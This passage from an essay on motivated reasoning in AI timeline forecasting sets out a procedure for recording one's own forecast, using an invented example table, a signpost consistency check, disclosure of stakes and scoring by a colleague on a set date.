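This is a good result for an hour of training, but it doesn't show that training cures motivated forecasting. Most of those forecasters had no fortune or career at stake in the answers, and they found out within months whether they were right. The football fans had a strong preference and got weekly feedback, and their bias lasted all season. Many superforecasters came out of the same tournaments and still underestimated AI. So a person with a stake in a forecast shouldn't rely on good intentions or a course alone, but should also write the forecast down in a way that makes later excuses difficult.

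### A procedure for one's own forecasts

Alexander thinks people should look for biases in themselves more than in others, because they know their own history and are less likely to make up accusations against themselves. The table uses invented numbers to show what an alignment researcher might write down before telling anyone her timeline.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Will a company sell AI that meets the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI by 31 December 2030? |
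| Forecast | 30% |
| Signpost | A model has a time horizon of 40 hours at 80% success by the end of 2027 (50% chance) |
| What would change it | Raise the forecast to 45% if this happens, and lower it to 15% if it doesn't |
| Stakes | Works at an alignment charity, has friends at an AI company, has said "2029" in public |
| Plan | Spend half her time on work that will be useful only if AGI arrives by 2030 |
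| Scoring | A colleague checks the signpost in January 2028 and the forecast in January 2031 |

The researcher should first settle the wording of the question, because the meaning of "AGI" can shift as evidence comes in. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor says the term is becoming less useful, which makes exact wording especially important. Even the professionals at the Forecasting Research Institute made a wording mistake in *Introducing LEAP*, where they presented an expected share of votes as a probability. A colleague who reads the question before anyone answers it might catch such a mistake. The researcher should also give a range of dates, because a single date hides how uncertain the forecast is. In spring 2026 the institute's median expert, assuming that AGI arrives this century, gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065.

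A forecaster who uses a model should choose its inputs and write down a reason for each before anyone runs it, so that she isn't tempted to adjust them until the date feels right. Publishing the separate inputs, and not only the date, lets others find mistakes later and gives critics more to examine than her motives. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews the model behind Cotra's 2020 forecast, which included separate estimates for spending on AI, the price of computing power, the length of training runs and the improvement of algorithms. Because these estimates were public, a later reviewer could compare them with what had happened and show that Cotra had underestimated how fast the effective computing power behind AI would grow.

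The signpost and the planned changes have to be consistent with the current forecast:

current forecast = chance of signpost × forecast if reached + chance of missing it × forecast if missed

In the example, 0.5 × 45% + 0.5 × 15% is 30%, which matches her current forecast. If she had planned to rise to 45% on good news but stay at 30% on bad news, the average would be 37.5%, which would mean that either her current forecast is too low or she isn't taking the possibility of bad news seriously. This check can catch a common form of motivated reasoning, in which people treat encouraging results as evidence and dismiss disappointing ones as noise.

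A forecaster who discloses her stakes lets readers decide how much to discount her forecast. De Neufville, for example, says that AI forecasters have nearly caught up with people, and mentions in the same article that he has been working with a company that makes them. Shares and salaries are the obvious stakes, but a forecast date she has already defended in public may influence her just as much. If nobody else can see an interest, she can look for the best books and arguments for the view she may be biased against, as Alexander does with communism. He suspects he is biased against it because many communists he met treated him badly.

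A forecaster's plan needs its own line, separate from her forecast, so that nobody mistakes her decision to spend half her working time on a technology for a 50% forecast that it will arrive. The separation also makes it harder for her to raise the forecast later just to justify the work she has done.

Finally, someone other than the forecaster should score the forecast on a date set in advance. If the forecaster gets credit as soon as AGI arrives, impatience can pull her toward early dates. Suppose she is sure that an event will happen within ten years and thinks every date in that period is equally likely. If credit at the end of the period is worth only 37% as much to her as credit today, Hoga and Lehmann's formula for impatient forecasters implies that she does best by reporting a 62% chance that the event happens in the first five years, even though she believes the chance is 50%. Giving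 credit only at the end of the period removes this incentive, and signposts due every year or two provide some feedback in the meantime.

The AI Futures Project, whose members have a lot at stake in short timelines, already does much of this. The group says in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that recording its 2025 forecasts in advance and comparing them with the results was useful. It repeated the exercise for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, uplift and public opinion, and invited anyone who disagreed to enter their own forecasts.
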